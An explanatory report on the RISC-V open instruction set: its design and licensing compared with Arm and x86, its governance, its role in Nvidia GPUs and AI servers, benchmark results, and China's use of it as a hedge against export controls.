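# RISC-V: an open instruction set as a way around Arm and x86

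## What RISC-V is and what its openness covers

RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") is a free, published instruction set architecture (ISA), a specification of the instructions that a processor executes. Four computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, began it in 2010 for their own research and teaching. The two ISAs that dominate computing, x86 and Arm, are proprietary. Intel and AMD control x86, which runs most PCs and servers, and the British company Arm licenses out the Arm ISA, which runs nearly all phones. These owners, or the governments they answer to, can refuse a customer. Anyone can build a RISC-V processor without paying a licence fee or signing a contract, and chip designers in many countries have adopted it for that reason, above all in China, where access to x86 and Arm has become uncertain.

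An ISA matters commercially because software depends on it. Programmers write in languages such as C, and a compiler translates their code into the instructions of one ISA. The compiled program runs on every chip that implements that ISA. Running it on other chips requires recompiling the source code or using emulation, which is slow. Waterman, one of RISC-V's four designers, traces the idea of a shared ISA to the IBM 360 in the thesis *Design of the RISC-V Instruction Set Architecture* (2016). The IBM 360 was a line of six computers that differed greatly in cost and speed but all ran the same programs.

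The same property makes it hard for buyers to switch. SiFive and RISC-V Foundation's *Instruction Sets Want to be Free!* (2017) put Arm's share of phones and tablets above 99%, and gave x86 the same share of laptops, desktops and servers. The slides gave this dominance as the reason Intel could not sell phone chips and Arm's partners could not sell servers. Arm has since won a real place in laptops and cloud servers, but it took large buyers and years of porting. Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm's *Answer and Defenses of Respondents*, filed when US regulators challenged Nvidia's purchase of Arm, attributes Arm's difficulty in PCs and servers to the established x86 ecosystem. The three companies had a motive to make Arm look weak, though the mechanism they describe is the usual one.

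### One instruction, bit by bit

Take the instruction `add x5, x6, x7`. It orders the chip to add the numbers in registers x6 and x7 and to put the sum in x5. Registers are small storage slots inside the processor; the 32-bit version of RISC-V has 31 general-purpose ones, plus x0, which always holds zero. In memory the instruction is the 32-bit word 0x007302B3, and the specification cuts that word into six fields:

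| Bits | Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31–25 | funct7 | 0000000 | with funct3, selects addition |
| 24–20 | rs2 | 00111 | second source: x7 |
| 19–15 | rs1 | 00110 | first source: x6 |
| 14–12 | funct3 | 000 | with funct7, selects addition |
| 11–7 | rd | 00101 | destination: x5 |
| 6–0 | opcode | 0110011 | arithmetic on registers |

The final two bits, 11, mark this as a 32-bit instruction. The other five opcode bits place it in the register arithmetic group, and the two funct fields select addition from that group. Changing one bit of funct7 gives 0x407302B3, which means subtraction. The chip can fetch x6 and x7 while it is still decoding the operation because, as Waterman points out, RISC-V keeps the register fields in the same place in every format that uses them. It then adds the two values, writes the result to x5 and moves on to the next instruction, four bytes later.

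An x86 chip would decode the same four bytes as two instructions, neither of them an addition. The first puts the number 2 in a small register, and the second is a conditional jump to the instruction that would run next anyway.

### Four layers

The specification defines what `add` must do, but not how the adder works, how many instructions the chip handles at once or how fast the clock runs. Those choices make up the core design, the circuit that carries out the ISA's instructions. Engineers need design software to simulate, lay out and check the circuit. To turn it into silicon, they need a foundry, a company such as Taiwan's TSMC that manufactures chips to other firms' designs.

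The RISC-V instruction set is free, but that does not make core designs, design software or manufacturing free. RISC-V International, the body that maintains the specification, compares it to a dictionary, which cannot run programs. The organization says in its FAQ that companies may keep the source code of a RISC-V core completely closed, and that building a core requires other intellectual property, which they may have to pay for.

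Many RISC-V cores are proprietary and for sale. *Andes Plots RISC-V Vector Heading* (Demler, 2020) reports that the Taiwanese firm Andes had a core with vector arithmetic ready before the vector specification was final. The core combined the open ISA with Andes's own proprietary instructions, and its first customer was putting it into a 7-nanometre chip. SiFive, founded by three of the Berkeley designers, planned to make custom chips but switched to selling reusable cores after a dozen large firms asked for them. RISC-V International's anniversary history, *High RISC, High Reward* (2025), attributes this demand to the cost of verification, the work of proving that a design behaves as specified. Verification often takes 75% of development time and cost, and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a 3-nanometre design. Groups such as ETH Zurich's PULP project offer free cores, but a firm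 that adopts one still has to trust or test it.

Some of the software used to design RISC-V chips is open and some is proprietary. Berkeley released Chisel, an open-source language for describing circuits, and many RISC-V designers have used it. Commercial teams also rely on proprietary simulators and test suites, including those of Imperas, now owned by the American company Synopsys. RISC-V's openness does not extend to manufacturing, because chips have to be made in a factory that somebody owns. When the Berkeley group compared its own core with an Arm core in 2014, both used the same TSMC manufacturing process.

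### Licences for Arm and x86

Arm offers two main licences. Foundation for American Innovation's *Who Owns the Machines* likens the standard technology licence to buying the blueprints of a prefabricated house. The customer puts a ready-made Arm core into its chip, accepts Arm's engineering choices and pays a royalty. An architectural licence covers only the instruction set, and the customer designs its own cores. Other deals fall between these two or go beyond them, and SemiAnalysis' *Arm and a Leg* describes Arm earning more at each step from the bare instruction set up to full chip design partnerships.

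Getting a licence was slow and expensive, at least in the early 2010s. In *Instruction Sets Should Be Free*, Asanović and Patterson (2014) estimated that a licence for a proprietary ISA took 6 to 24 months to negotiate and cost $1 million to $10 million. They counted about 15 big companies with the right to design new Arm cores. These figures are old and come from campaigners for open ISAs. Even companies with an architectural licence could not remove or add instructions. Arm loosened that rule in October 2019, when it began to let licensees add their own instructions to Cortex-M, its small cores for embedded devices (Krewell, 2019, *Arm Responds to RISC-V, and More*).

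x86 has no comparable licensing business. Intel and AMD each own part of the architecture, and The Chip Letter's *Qualcomm RISCs, Arm Pulls* interprets their joint advisory group of October 2024 as an admission that neither fully controls the platform. Outsiders have occasionally managed to sell compatible processors. The Japanese firm NEC, for example, won the right in court to sell processors compatible with Intel's 8086 without paying fees. But a newcomer today would have to implement about 1,300 instructions, by Waterman's count, and would risk a lawsuit from Intel, which has often sued.

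### The Berkeley project

In 2010 the Berkeley group needed an ISA for its next round of research. Andrew Waterman, then a graduate student, proposed reviving Alpha, an abandoned design from Digital Equipment Corporation, because he thought porting software to a new ISA would cost billions of dollars. His professor, Krste Asanović, wanted to design a new one. Waterman conceded on 18 May, and he, Asanović, fellow student Yunsup Lee and Professor David Patterson set aside three months that summer for the work. The part of the specification that ordinary programs use took four years.

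The group rejected x86 as "impossible" and Arm as "mostly impossible," according to the 2017 slides. Both were very complex and had intellectual property problems, and Arm did not yet have 64-bit addresses. Arm announced a 64-bit ISA a year later, with 1,070 instructions and a 5,778-page manual. Waterman grants that proprietary ISAs permit some academic research, but they rule out making and sharing a complete working design, which the group wanted to do.

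Open ISAs existed before RISC-V. SPARC V8, from Sun Microsystems, was an open standard, but it kept 1980s design decisions that made fast chips harder to build, and its later development had become proprietary. OpenRISC was free, but its specification was closely tied to one particular processor. An owner could also abandon an ISA, as Compaq did with Alpha after buying the company that owned it.

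The group published its first specification in May 2011 and froze the base instruction set in 2014. RISC-V International stresses that nobody filed patents on RISC-V and that its ideas go back at least 40 years. Intel and Microsoft helped pay for the early work by giving the Berkeley laboratory $10 million over five years for parallel computing in general. Reuters later wrote of technology "developed with Pentagon support", but RISC-V International says that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the building of some early processors and later development, not the original definition of the ISA.

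The 32-bit version of the frozen base, RV32I, has only 47 instructions, and a minimal chip can implement just 40 in hardware. The 47 cover whole-number arithmetic, comparisons, jumps, and moving data between registers and memory, which is enough to run a modern operating system. Everything else comes in optional extensions, most of them known by a letter: M for multiplication and division; A for operations that let several processors share memory safely; F and D for fractional numbers at two precisions; C for 16-bit short forms that shrink programs; and V for vectors, where one instruction works on many numbers. The designers also permanently reserved part of the encoding for non-standard instructions, so a firm can add its own there without asking permission.

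### The 2014 argument and Arm's reply

Asanović and Patterson made the public case for a free instruction set in August 2014. Networking and operating systems had flourished on open standards, and they found no technical reason why instruction sets should differ. They argued that the owners' patents cover quirks of their instruction sets, and that outsiders write almost all the software. Many people can design an instruction set, the popular ones are not admired, and open bodies have long tested compatibility for standards such as Ethernet. A proprietary instruction set can also disappear if its owner goes out of business. In practice, they argued, a proprietary instruction set allows cores that are closed or licensed, while a free one also allows cores that anyone may change and share. They expected this to bring more competition, cheaper chips, and designs open enough to make it hard for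 a government agency to hide a trapdoor.

The argument so far supports any free ISA. To justify choosing RISC-V, they compared it with SPARC V8 and OpenRISC on code size, very high-precision arithmetic, address lengths up to 128 bits, and a base-plus-extensions structure. Only RISC-V met all four criteria. But they had designed RISC-V and chosen the criteria themselves, and commercial machines don't yet need 128-bit addresses. Their hardware evidence is better. A 64-bit Berkeley core took up about half the area of Arm's 32-bit Cortex-A5, excluding caches, and did slightly more work per clock cycle on a standard benchmark. The core was small and simple, so the result has little bearing on servers. Asanović later said that RISC-V won because of its openness rather than its technical merit.

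Arm answered in the trade journal *Microprocessor Report* with "The Case for Licensed Instruction Sets", by Ian Smythe and Ian Ferguson of Arm. RISC-V International links to both this article and an extended version of the Berkeley paper. Some years later Arm launched a website for a wider audience, riscv-basics.com, which attacked RISC-V on cost, ecosystem, fragmentation, security and design assurance. In *Rattled Arm Launches Anti-RISC-V Marketing Campaign*, an article openly hostile to Arm, AB Open objected that Arm had published no data to support its claims.

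Two of Arm's points are still valid. On cost and design assurance, the verification figures in RISC-V International's own history show why a free ISA may save a firm only a small part of the cost of a processor, and why so many firms buy a tested core instead. Dave Christie of AMD made the point about the ecosystem more broadly in Hill, Christie and Patterson's *Open-source versus Proprietary ISAs*, arguing that the commercial ISAs had served as effective standards and that their stability had encouraged the development of the software and tools users depend on. Patterson answered that outsiders write the software, which is true, but they write it for chips that people already own, a problem Waterman had worried about in 2010.

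### Fragmentation and profiles

Fragmentation was the criticism most specific to RISC-V. If every designer may choose among dozens of extensions and invent more, a program built for one company's chip may fail on another's. This hardly matters to a maker of disk controllers, which writes all the software for its own chip, but it matters a great deal for phones, PCs and servers, whose owners expect to install finished programs. Software suppliers for those devices will build for the features that every chip has, so features that only some makers include go unused, and all the chips look slow.

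RISC-V International defines profiles, which are agreed lists of extensions that a chip must have. Software suppliers can then produce a single build for all chips that comply with a profile. RISC-V International's *RVA23 Profiles* (2024) sets the current list for 64-bit processors that run full operating systems. It requires the vector extension, which was optional in the previous profile, and the hypervisor extension, which lets one machine run several operating systems side by side. In RISC-V International's *RISC-V Announces Ratification of the RVA23 Profile Standard* (2024), Google says it is making RVA23 the baseline for Android on RISC-V.

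Compliance with profiles is voluntary. Andrea Gallo, then head of technology at RISC-V International, denied in Electronic Design's *RISC-V RVA23* (2025) that RISC-V was fragmenting, but conceded that the organisation cannot mandate the features a software ecosystem uses. Suppliers will settle on whatever the chips in the field have in common, and chips that predate RVA23 may well lack vectors. Designers can still add custom instructions on top of a profile. Andes advertises them as a way for customers to set their RVA23 products apart, but a program that relies on them will not run on chips without them. RVA23 also deliberately leaves some differences in place. Encryption instructions are optional and come in two families, one for the algorithms of the US standards institute NIST and one for ShangMi, the Chinese national ciphers. Future matrix instructions, which are useful for AI arithmetic,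 may also stay optional because they take up so much circuitry. RISC-V International can penalise departures from the specification's framework only through its trademark, by barring such designs from using the RISC-V name.

### RISC-V International

By 2015 the designers wanted a permanent organization to maintain the standard, since graduate projects tend to end when the students leave. The RISC-V Foundation began that year as a non-profit in Delaware. Its founding members included Google, Nvidia and IBM, and it has given their total number as both 36 and 42. In 2019 it ratified the base ISA and promised that software written to the base would always work on RISC-V processors.

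By then the US-based foundation had more than 325 members, including Huawei and Alibaba. *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, reported that the foundation planned to move because foreign members were concerned about possible US trade restrictions. According to Swissinfo, Calista Redmond, then chief executive, had heard from around the world that members "would be a lot more comfortable" if the organisation were incorporated outside the United States. In March 2020 it incorporated in Switzerland as the RISC-V International Association.

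RISC-V International's official explanation for its move to Switzerland is milder than the press reports. It says the move was meant to reassure firms making investments over 50 years or more, and that it did not respond to any one country, company or event or get around any existing restriction. *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the motive as avoiding possible breaches of US sanctions on Huawei and other Chinese members. The two accounts differ mostly in tone, because members could only have feared losing access if they thought a government might cut it off, and in 2019 the government they had in mind was the American one. The question of how much legal protection a Swiss address gives later came up in Congress.

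By late 2024, RISC-V International had more than 4,500 members in 70 countries, working in over 80 technical groups. Its *RISC-V Specs Under Development* reserves the drafting of specifications for members and sets out the steps for approving a new extension. A group plans and drafts the extension, then gives all members two weeks to review a stable version. Once an architecture committee decides the text is ready, a 30-day public review follows, in which outsiders can comment and the drafters must address every comment. The technical steering committee then approves the extension, and the board of directors, made up of member representatives, ratifies it as version 1.0. A company that left or lost its membership would give up its say in future extensions and its right to the trademark, but it could keep building chips from the specifications already ratified, because these stay under permanently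 open licences.

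## RISC-V in AI accelerators and servers

In an AI server, an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia, does the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of an AI model's work. A general-purpose host processor runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerator. RISC-V cores can serve as small controllers inside the accelerator, as programmable cores beside its matrix units, or as the cores of the host processor. Nvidia already ships RISC-V controllers in very large numbers. RISC-V hosts are at a much earlier stage, and most of those outside China are still test machines.

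### Controllers inside Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's GPUs contain microcontrollers, very small processors that manage power levels, security checks, video decoding and displays. For about ten years, Nvidia used its own microcontroller design, Falcon, which had its own instruction set and could handle only 32-bit addresses, but the company needed 64-bit addresses. In *RISC-V at NVIDIA* (2024), Nvidia vice president Frans Sijstermans describes the decision to use RISC-V as made nine years earlier, which would be 2015. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) dates the start of the changeover to 2016.

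Each Nvidia chip now has between 10 and 40 RISC-V cores. Nvidia estimates that it shipped more than a billion of these cores in 2024, which works out to roughly 25 million to 100 million chips.

The most important of these controllers is the GPU System Processor, which Nvidia introduced with its Turing generation of GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024*. Previously, driver software on the host set individual control registers inside the GPU. Now the driver sends higher-level commands to the System Processor, which translates them into register settings. When several virtual machines share a GPU, software on the System Processor also isolates them from one another.

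Nvidia has used the freedom to modify RISC-V to add more than 20 extensions of its own, including support for 2-kilobyte memory pages, which made its older software run 50% faster. RISC-V International approved one of these extensions, a security feature called pointer masking, as part of the standard. The switch did not free Nvidia from Arm or Intel, because RISC-V replaced Nvidia's own instruction set. At most, it saved Nvidia from becoming an Arm customer for these parts too.

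None of these controllers does the arithmetic. RISC-V International's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* (2024) points out that the compute cores in Nvidia's GPUs have their own proprietary instruction set, and the RISC-V cores only control them. Leading accelerators usually work this way, so the presence of RISC-V in a chip is a very poor guide to how fast it runs an AI model.

### Cores beside the matrix units

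RISC-V cores do some of the arithmetic in Nvidia's Deep Learning Accelerator, a block that the company builds into some of its AI chips, though not into its GPUs. Dedicated circuits carry out a neural network's convolutions and matrix multiplications, which are the bulk of the work. A RISC-V core with a 1,024-bit vector unit, wide enough for 32 32-bit numbers at once, handles most of the other layers, such as the activation functions applied between multiplications. A second, simpler RISC-V core controls the whole block.

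Designers put a programmable core in an AI accelerator because researchers keep inventing new kinds of layer. A fixed circuit cannot run an operation its designers did not foresee, while a programmable core needs only newly compiled code. The core design firm SiFive sells its Intelligence series for this purpose. Jon Peddie Research's *SiFive makes the case for RISC-V as the control layer* (2026) summarises the company's sales argument that hardwired control logic is hard to change when algorithms change, and that leaving the job to the host adds delay and ties up the host. SiFive's cores instead prepare the data, start operations on the customer's matrix engine and do the small calculations in between.

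A company that adopts such a core still has to design or buy the matrix engine. The open instruction set gives the company compilers and a choice of core suppliers for the programmable part.

### Why a host needs CUDA or ROCm

Most programs for Nvidia GPUs use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. The compiler for a CUDA program produces one set of instructions for the host CPU and another for the GPU. The host copies data into the GPU's memory, starts a function on the GPU, copies the results back and does any sequential work that comes next, often repeating these steps many times. The host therefore needs versions of Nvidia's drivers and libraries compiled for its instruction set. Nvidia has long supplied them for x86 and Arm. Without RISC-V versions, a RISC-V host cannot run CUDA programs on an Nvidia GPU.

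In July 2025, at a RISC-V conference in China, Nvidia announced that it was porting CUDA to RISC-V. The port lets a RISC-V processor act as the host for Nvidia's GPUs, though some observers thought it meant that CUDA programs would run on RISC-V chips instead of GPUs (XPU.pub, 2025). RISC-V International's *Nvidia to bring CUDA platform support to the RISC-V* (2025) reported that Nvidia gave no release date and that completion depended partly on other firms producing RISC-V processors fit for data centres. Nvidia's engineers were working on simulated machines because they lacked real ones. Sijstermans told RISC-V International that they needed server-class processors that met RVA23, the current profile, on boards with slots for GPUs.

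At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Sijstermans said that Nvidia had at least three RVA23 processors in its laboratories, up from none a year earlier (Burke, *SiFive BigSky Ships the First RISC-V Server*, Futurum, 2026). CUDA's requirements beyond the published RISC-V standards filled about two pages. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA RISC-V for NVIDIA GPUs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the two main requirements. The host's hardware must keep its caches consistent with data that the GPU reads and writes, so that software does not have to keep clearing them. It must also let one GPU write directly into another's memory, which avoids copying the data through the host.

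Only Nvidia can finish porting CUDA to RISC-V, so a buyer who picks a RISC-V host to avoid depending on Arm or Intel will still depend on Nvidia for this software. AMD's counterpart, ROCm, is open-source, so outsiders can do much of the porting themselves.

### The server platform specification

RVA23 specifies which instructions a processor must have. An operating system also needs conventions for starting the machine, finding its devices and reading its clock. Makers of x86 servers settled these long ago, so one copy of Linux or Windows starts on nearly all of their machines. RISC-V had no agreed equivalent until RISC-V International's *The RISC-V Server Platform* (2026) was ratified on 6 May 2026.

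The specification aims to let an operating system supplier ship one binary image for every compliant server, according to RISC-V International's *Introduction*. Its *Server Platform Hardware Rules* contains the detailed requirements. The processor must implement RVA23 and several other extensions, including a source of random numbers, which servers need when they start up. The firmware must follow UEFI and ACPI, the standards PCs already use to start up and to describe hardware to the operating system. Every server must have a dedicated security subsystem, isolated from the main processor, and must check signatures on firmware updates. Makers may add their own features.

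Some of the rules reflect how much server equipment is still designed for x86. Graphics and network cards carry small start-up drivers, which most card makers supply only for x86. The specification therefore recommends that a RISC-V server emulate an x86 processor just long enough to run them, as Arm servers do.

### BigSky and Arbel

SiFive's was the first of Nvidia's test processors to appear in public. On 24 August 2026, SiFive (2026) introduced the BigSky SF-2U870, a rack-mounted server with 32 of its P870-D cores, 256 GB of memory and four slots for GPUs or other cards. The company calls it the first "enterprise-grade" RISC-V server of its size, a qualification that matters because researchers were already running servers with chips from the Chinese firm Sophgo.

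SiFive built BigSky so that customers for its core designs could port, tune and test their software. A cloud company that designs its own server chip around SiFive's cores faces several years of software work, and Burke thinks BigSky lets it start that work long before the chip exists. BigSky runs standard releases of Ubuntu and Red Hat Linux, but a release that boots may not be fully tested. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, rebuilt roughly 30,000 software packages for RVA23 but could fully test only about 3,000, because it had to use emulated processors that were often too slow to finish the tests. Real servers such as BigSky should help it test the rest.

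Nvidia's CUDA and AMD's ROCm both run on BigSky, though neither port looks finished. SiFive had CUDA working at the launch, with BigSky as the host for large language models on Nvidia GPUs, and described the port as continuing work with Nvidia. Three weeks later, SiFive and AMD showed ROCm on BigSky running a small Google model, Gemma4-E2B, on AMD graphics cards. The companies described the machine as a "demonstration-only system" in their announcement, carried by Design & Reuse as *SiFive and AMD Collaborate to Optimize AMD ROCm on RISC-V Datacenter Servers*. An AMD vice president called the result "an early step".

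In Nvidia's densest racks, a host processor must do more than support CUDA, because it connects to the GPUs over Nvidia's own link, NVLink. Through its NVLink Fusion program, Nvidia lets other firms build processors with that connection. SiFive is the RISC-V partner, but it plans to use NVLink in future products, and BigSky lacks it. Nvidia is also an investor in SiFive, and it sells its own Arm-based host processor, Vera, for the same racks.

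The startup NextSilicon instead plans to sell a finished server processor built from its own RISC-V core, Arbel, which it designed as a host for its accelerators. The table compares the two, with details from SiFive's launch announcement and product page, SiFive's *BigSky SF-2U870*, and from ServerNews' *NextSilicon готовит 128-ядерные серверные RISC-V-процессоры для ИИ и НРС* (2026).

| | BigSky | Arbel processor |
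|---|---|---|
| Product | Development server | Production processor |
| Cores | 32 | 64 or 128 |
| Clock speed | 2.0 GHz (announcement) or 2.2 GHz (product page) | 3.4 GHz, planned |
| Manufacturing | TSMC, 6 nm | Finer than the test chip's TSMC 5 nm |
| Availability | Limited quantities since August 2026 | First quarter of 2028, planned |
| Published performance | None at launch | Company estimates |

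On paper, Arbel is much more powerful than the P870-D. Each core can take in 10 instructions at a time, against the P870-D's 6, and has four 128-bit vector units. Customers already have a development chip with the core, XPU.pub reports, but the 64-core and 128-core processors do not yet exist in silicon. NextSilicon compares Arbel favourably with rival processors on its website, but it used its own simulations for the rivals' scores, and buyers in 2028 will compare Arbel with the x86 and Arm processors available then.

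### Measured performance of the SG2044

Independent measurements exist for an older, more modest chip, the SG2044 from Sophgo, a company under US sanctions. The chip has 64 XuanTie C920 cores from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary. *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (Venieri, Madella et al., October 2026) called it the most advanced RISC-V server processor of its kind on the market. The researchers, mostly from the University of Bologna and the Italian computing centre CINECA, compared it with a machine that has two Intel Xeon 8480+ processors and with Nvidia's Grace Superchip, which joins two Arm processors. Both are common among the world's top supercomputers.

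All three machines ran the same version of Linux, the same compiler and the same open-source mathematical library. The tests included Linpack, which solves a large set of linear equations and is the standard benchmark for ranking supercomputers; OpenFOAM, which simulated airflow around a car body; and GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter language model, which ran on the processors without a GPU. The team kept each problem the same size as it used more cores, except in Linpack, where it fitted the problem to each machine's memory.

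| Test | SG2044, 64 cores | Intel, 112 cores | Grace, 144 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack (billion operations per second) | 294 | 5,210 | 2,818 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 107 | 409 | 662 |
| OpenFOAM (seconds; lower is better) | 285 | 45 | 34 |
| Language model, reading the prompt (tokens per second) | 65 | 489 | 587 |
| Language model, writing the answer (tokens per second, 64 cores on each) | 17.4 | 14.0 | 50.9 |
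| Typical peak power (watts) | 95 | 1,000 | 500 |

According to the paper's summary, the SG2044 is 8 to 15 times behind its two rivals, but the full results range from about 6 times behind Intel in OpenFOAM to nearly 18 times in Linpack. Both rivals are two-processor machines, so the gaps per processor are roughly half as large. On the other hand, neither rival is its maker's latest, and Intel's math library might have raised the Xeon's scores.

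Most of the gap comes from the core design and the manufacturing process. An SG2044 core has 128 bits of vector hardware, against 512 bits in Grace and 1,024 in the Xeon, and TSMC makes the chip on a 12-nanometre process that is several generations old. The two Intel results fit this explanation because Linpack uses vectors heavily and OpenFOAM hardly uses them. The RISC-V instruction set allows wider vectors, and Nvidia's RISC-V core in the Deep Learning Accelerator has a vector unit eight times as wide as the SG2044's.

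The SG2044 beat the Intel machine only in generating the answer, and that result should be interpreted with caution. To produce each token, the processor must fetch much of the model from memory, so memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed. The Intel machine has almost four times the SG2044's bandwidth but was still slower, with 48 of its cores idle. Its speed rose only sixfold between 1 core and 64, which suggests that the software made poor use of its two linked processors. Grace generated the answer almost three times as fast as the SG2044.

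The energy results are better for RISC-V. The SG2044 produced 0.209 tokens per joule when writing the answer, against 0.159 for Grace and 0.017 for Intel. In Linpack it came last, though not by much, with 3.16 billion operations per joule against 3.98 for Grace and 4.21 for Intel. Small differences in efficiency may not mean much, because the machines' sensors measure different things and Venieri and colleagues had to model the power that fans and other parts draw.

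An earlier study, *Is RISC-V ready for High Performance Computing?* (Brown, 2025), used NASA's suite of scientific benchmarks to compare the SG2044 with server processors from 2017 to 2019. Sophgo provided access to the machine. On pure computation, the SG2044 roughly matched an Intel Skylake processor core for core. On three larger programs that imitate real fluid simulations, a 64-core AMD processor from 2019 was about twice as fast as the SG2044.

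Brown also found that performance still depends heavily on compilers. Sophgo's previous chip, the SG2042, followed a draft of the vector extension that mainstream compilers do not support, so programmers needed a special compiler version from T-Head to use its vector instructions. The SG2044 follows the ratified standard, but on one benchmark the compiler's vector code ran at 37% of the speed of ordinary code on a single core, and Brown did not find a full explanation.

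### RISC-V in working data centres

Data centres with Nvidia GPUs already use RISC-V, because the GPUs contain RISC-V controllers. Evidence for the other two roles is weaker. Jon Peddie Research states that Google's data centres use SiFive's X200, one of the Intelligence cores, as an "AI compute host", but gives no source or quantity. Burke reports that the Canadian firm Tenstorrent ships systems with its own RISC-V core, Ascalon, for running AI models, but does not name any buyers.

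Sophgo sells RISC-V chips for general-purpose servers, and the University of Bologna runs them in a research cluster called Monte Cimone. SiFive says that unnamed cloud, software and chip companies are running workloads on BigSky, but BigSky is a development server, so they are testing software. Qualcomm bought the RISC-V server designer Ventana in December 2025 and has processors on its roadmap. Burke compares RISC-V's position with Arm's in about 2018, when Arm servers had working software but few large users. Google has since moved 30% of its internal applications to its own Arm processor, Axion. ServeTheHome expects broader use of RISC-V servers to take perhaps two more generations of processors.

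## Alibaba's XuanTie C950 and China's use of RISC-V as a hedge

Chinese companies have more reason than Google or Qualcomm to invest in RISC-V servers while the servers are still slow. Arm and AMD have withheld designs from Chinese customers because of export controls. Most of those customers still use Arm and x86 where they can, and develop RISC-V as a hedge against losing access to more designs.

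### Designs that Arm and AMD withheld

In May 2019 the US government restricted exports to Huawei. The BBC reported from internal memos that Arm had told its staff to suspend work with the company. Arm is British, but it believed its designs contained American technology. By October it had decided that its current architecture was of British origin, and it resumed supplying Huawei. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell Alibaba its Neoverse V cores, then its fastest for servers, because it expected the American and British governments to deny export licences.

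AMD licensed its first Zen x86 design in 2016 to joint ventures with a Chinese partner, and the Chinese firm Hygon sells server processors based on it. In 2019 the United States put Hygon on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports of controlled American goods and technology need a licence. AMD said it would not hand over any later designs. Hygon kept developing the one it had, and *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the company has presented a processor with up to 128 cores. Hygon lost access to AMD's later work, but an old licence can evidently support new products for years.

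RISC-V protects against some of these restrictions. Nobody can suspend a customer's right to use the instruction set, as Arm briefly did with Huawei. But RISC-V does not include a core design, which is what Arm refused to supply to Alibaba, so Alibaba had to design one or find another supplier.

### Chinese policy and the "half of all chips" figure

Reuters reported in March 2025 that eight Chinese government bodies were drafting the first national guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V chips and might publish it that month. The policy that Chinese media cited in late 2026 is more general. *聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局*, a Securities Daily article (冀, 2026), reports that the industry ministry promised at a 2026 conference to speed up the RISC-V industry's development. The electronics manufacturing plan for 2026–2030 also lists RISC-V research and commercialisation among its tasks. The article mentions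 no quota or purchasing rule in either the promise or the plan.

State money also reaches the industry through investment funds and state-owned companies. When the RISC-V designer Eswin Computing listed in Hong Kong in October 2026, local state funds and industrial investors made up most of its cornerstone investors. The state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom are helping to develop an open core.

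Articles on China's position often repeat that half of the RISC-V chips shipped in 2022 were Chinese. Tech Wire Asia (2023) puts the total at more than 10 billion chips and credits RISC-V International for the figure. The figure is weak because RISC-V International, which promotes the instruction set, collects no royalties, so chipmakers don't have to report their sales to it. It is also unclear whether chips "coming from China" were designed by Chinese firms or made in Chinese factories for others. And because the figure is a count of units, it gives a washing machine controller the same weight as a server processor.

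The total looks doubtful too. *玄铁RISC-V生态大会在沪举行,玄铁CPU已落地200多款量产芯片* (李, 2026) reports that the research firm SHD Group expects shipments of 36 billion in 2031, after growth of 31.7% a year. If shipments had grown at that rate since 2022, they would have been about 3 billion that year. The 10 billion may therefore have been a count of cores, or of everything shipped up to 2022.

Later figures also conflict. 冀 quotes Ni Guangnan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, as saying that RISC-V already has 25% of the world processor market. The research firm Omdia forecasts about the same share for 2030, according to 凤凰网's *阿里达摩院：玄铁芯片出货超60亿颗，首发车规增强芯片E908A* (2026).

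Participation is better evidence of China's weight in RISC-V. In 2023 nearly half of RISC-V International's 21 premier members were Chinese, among them Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, ZTE and Tencent. An Omdia analyst estimated that 60 to 80% of start-ups using RISC-V were Chinese. Nine Chinese chip firms, including Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, had also agreed not to sue one another over patents. The pact was useful to them because a RISC-V core's circuits can still infringe patents.

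### The C950 is a core design

DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, introduced the XuanTie C950 on 24 March 2026 at its RISC-V conference in Shanghai. Alibaba said the C950 had been "verified on a 5nm process", according to TrendForce's *Alibaba Unveils RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU for AI Agents* (2026). Companies describe a design this way when they have tested it in silicon or prepared it for a given process. Much of the press went further and called the C950 a chip.

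The specifications also suggest that the C950 is a design for customers to use in their own chips, not a finished chip. CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950* (2026) calls it "CPU IP", the industry's term for a reusable design, and lists five possible sizes for each core's second-level cache, from 256 KB to 3 MB, whereas a finished chip has one size. The customer picks the size, groups the cores in clusters of up to eight, and builds the rest of the chip around them. 网易's *玄铁出货超60亿颗！达摩院补齐软硬生态，重塑RISC-V高端局！* (2026) reports that Meng Jianyi, DAMO's chief scientist, said in October 2026 that he expected the first server products with the C950 in 2027.

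The C950 is a licensable core, comparable to SiFive's P870-D, and Alibaba is in the same business as SiFive and Arm. Alibaba's customers have shipped more than 6 billion chips containing XuanTie cores, nearly all for embedded uses such as wireless links, displays and audio.

The C950 is a large core that decodes eight instructions at a time, against six for the P870-D, and runs at up to 3.2 GHz. While one instruction waits for data from memory, the core can search more than 1,000 others for ones that are ready to run. It implements all the required and optional extensions of RVA23.1, an update of the profile that server software targets. DAMO also sells a toolkit that lets licensees modify the core, something Arm allows only in a few cases.

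### A score on a retired benchmark

Alibaba's headline result is a single-core score of more than 70 on SPECint2006, a suite of 12 programs that work on whole numbers, including a compiler, a chess engine and a video encoder. Each program is rated by dividing the time a 1997 Sun workstation needed by the time the new machine takes. The score is the geometric mean of the 12 ratios, so a C950 core runs these programs about 70 times as fast as the Sun did. Dividing the score by the clock speed gives about 22 points per GHz, which allows a rough comparison of core designs that run at different speeds.

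| Core | Designer | SPECint2006 points per GHz |
|---|---|---|
| X100 | SpacemiT | more than 9 |
| C925 | Alibaba | more than 12 |
| C930 | Alibaba | 17 |
| C950 | Alibaba | more than 22 |

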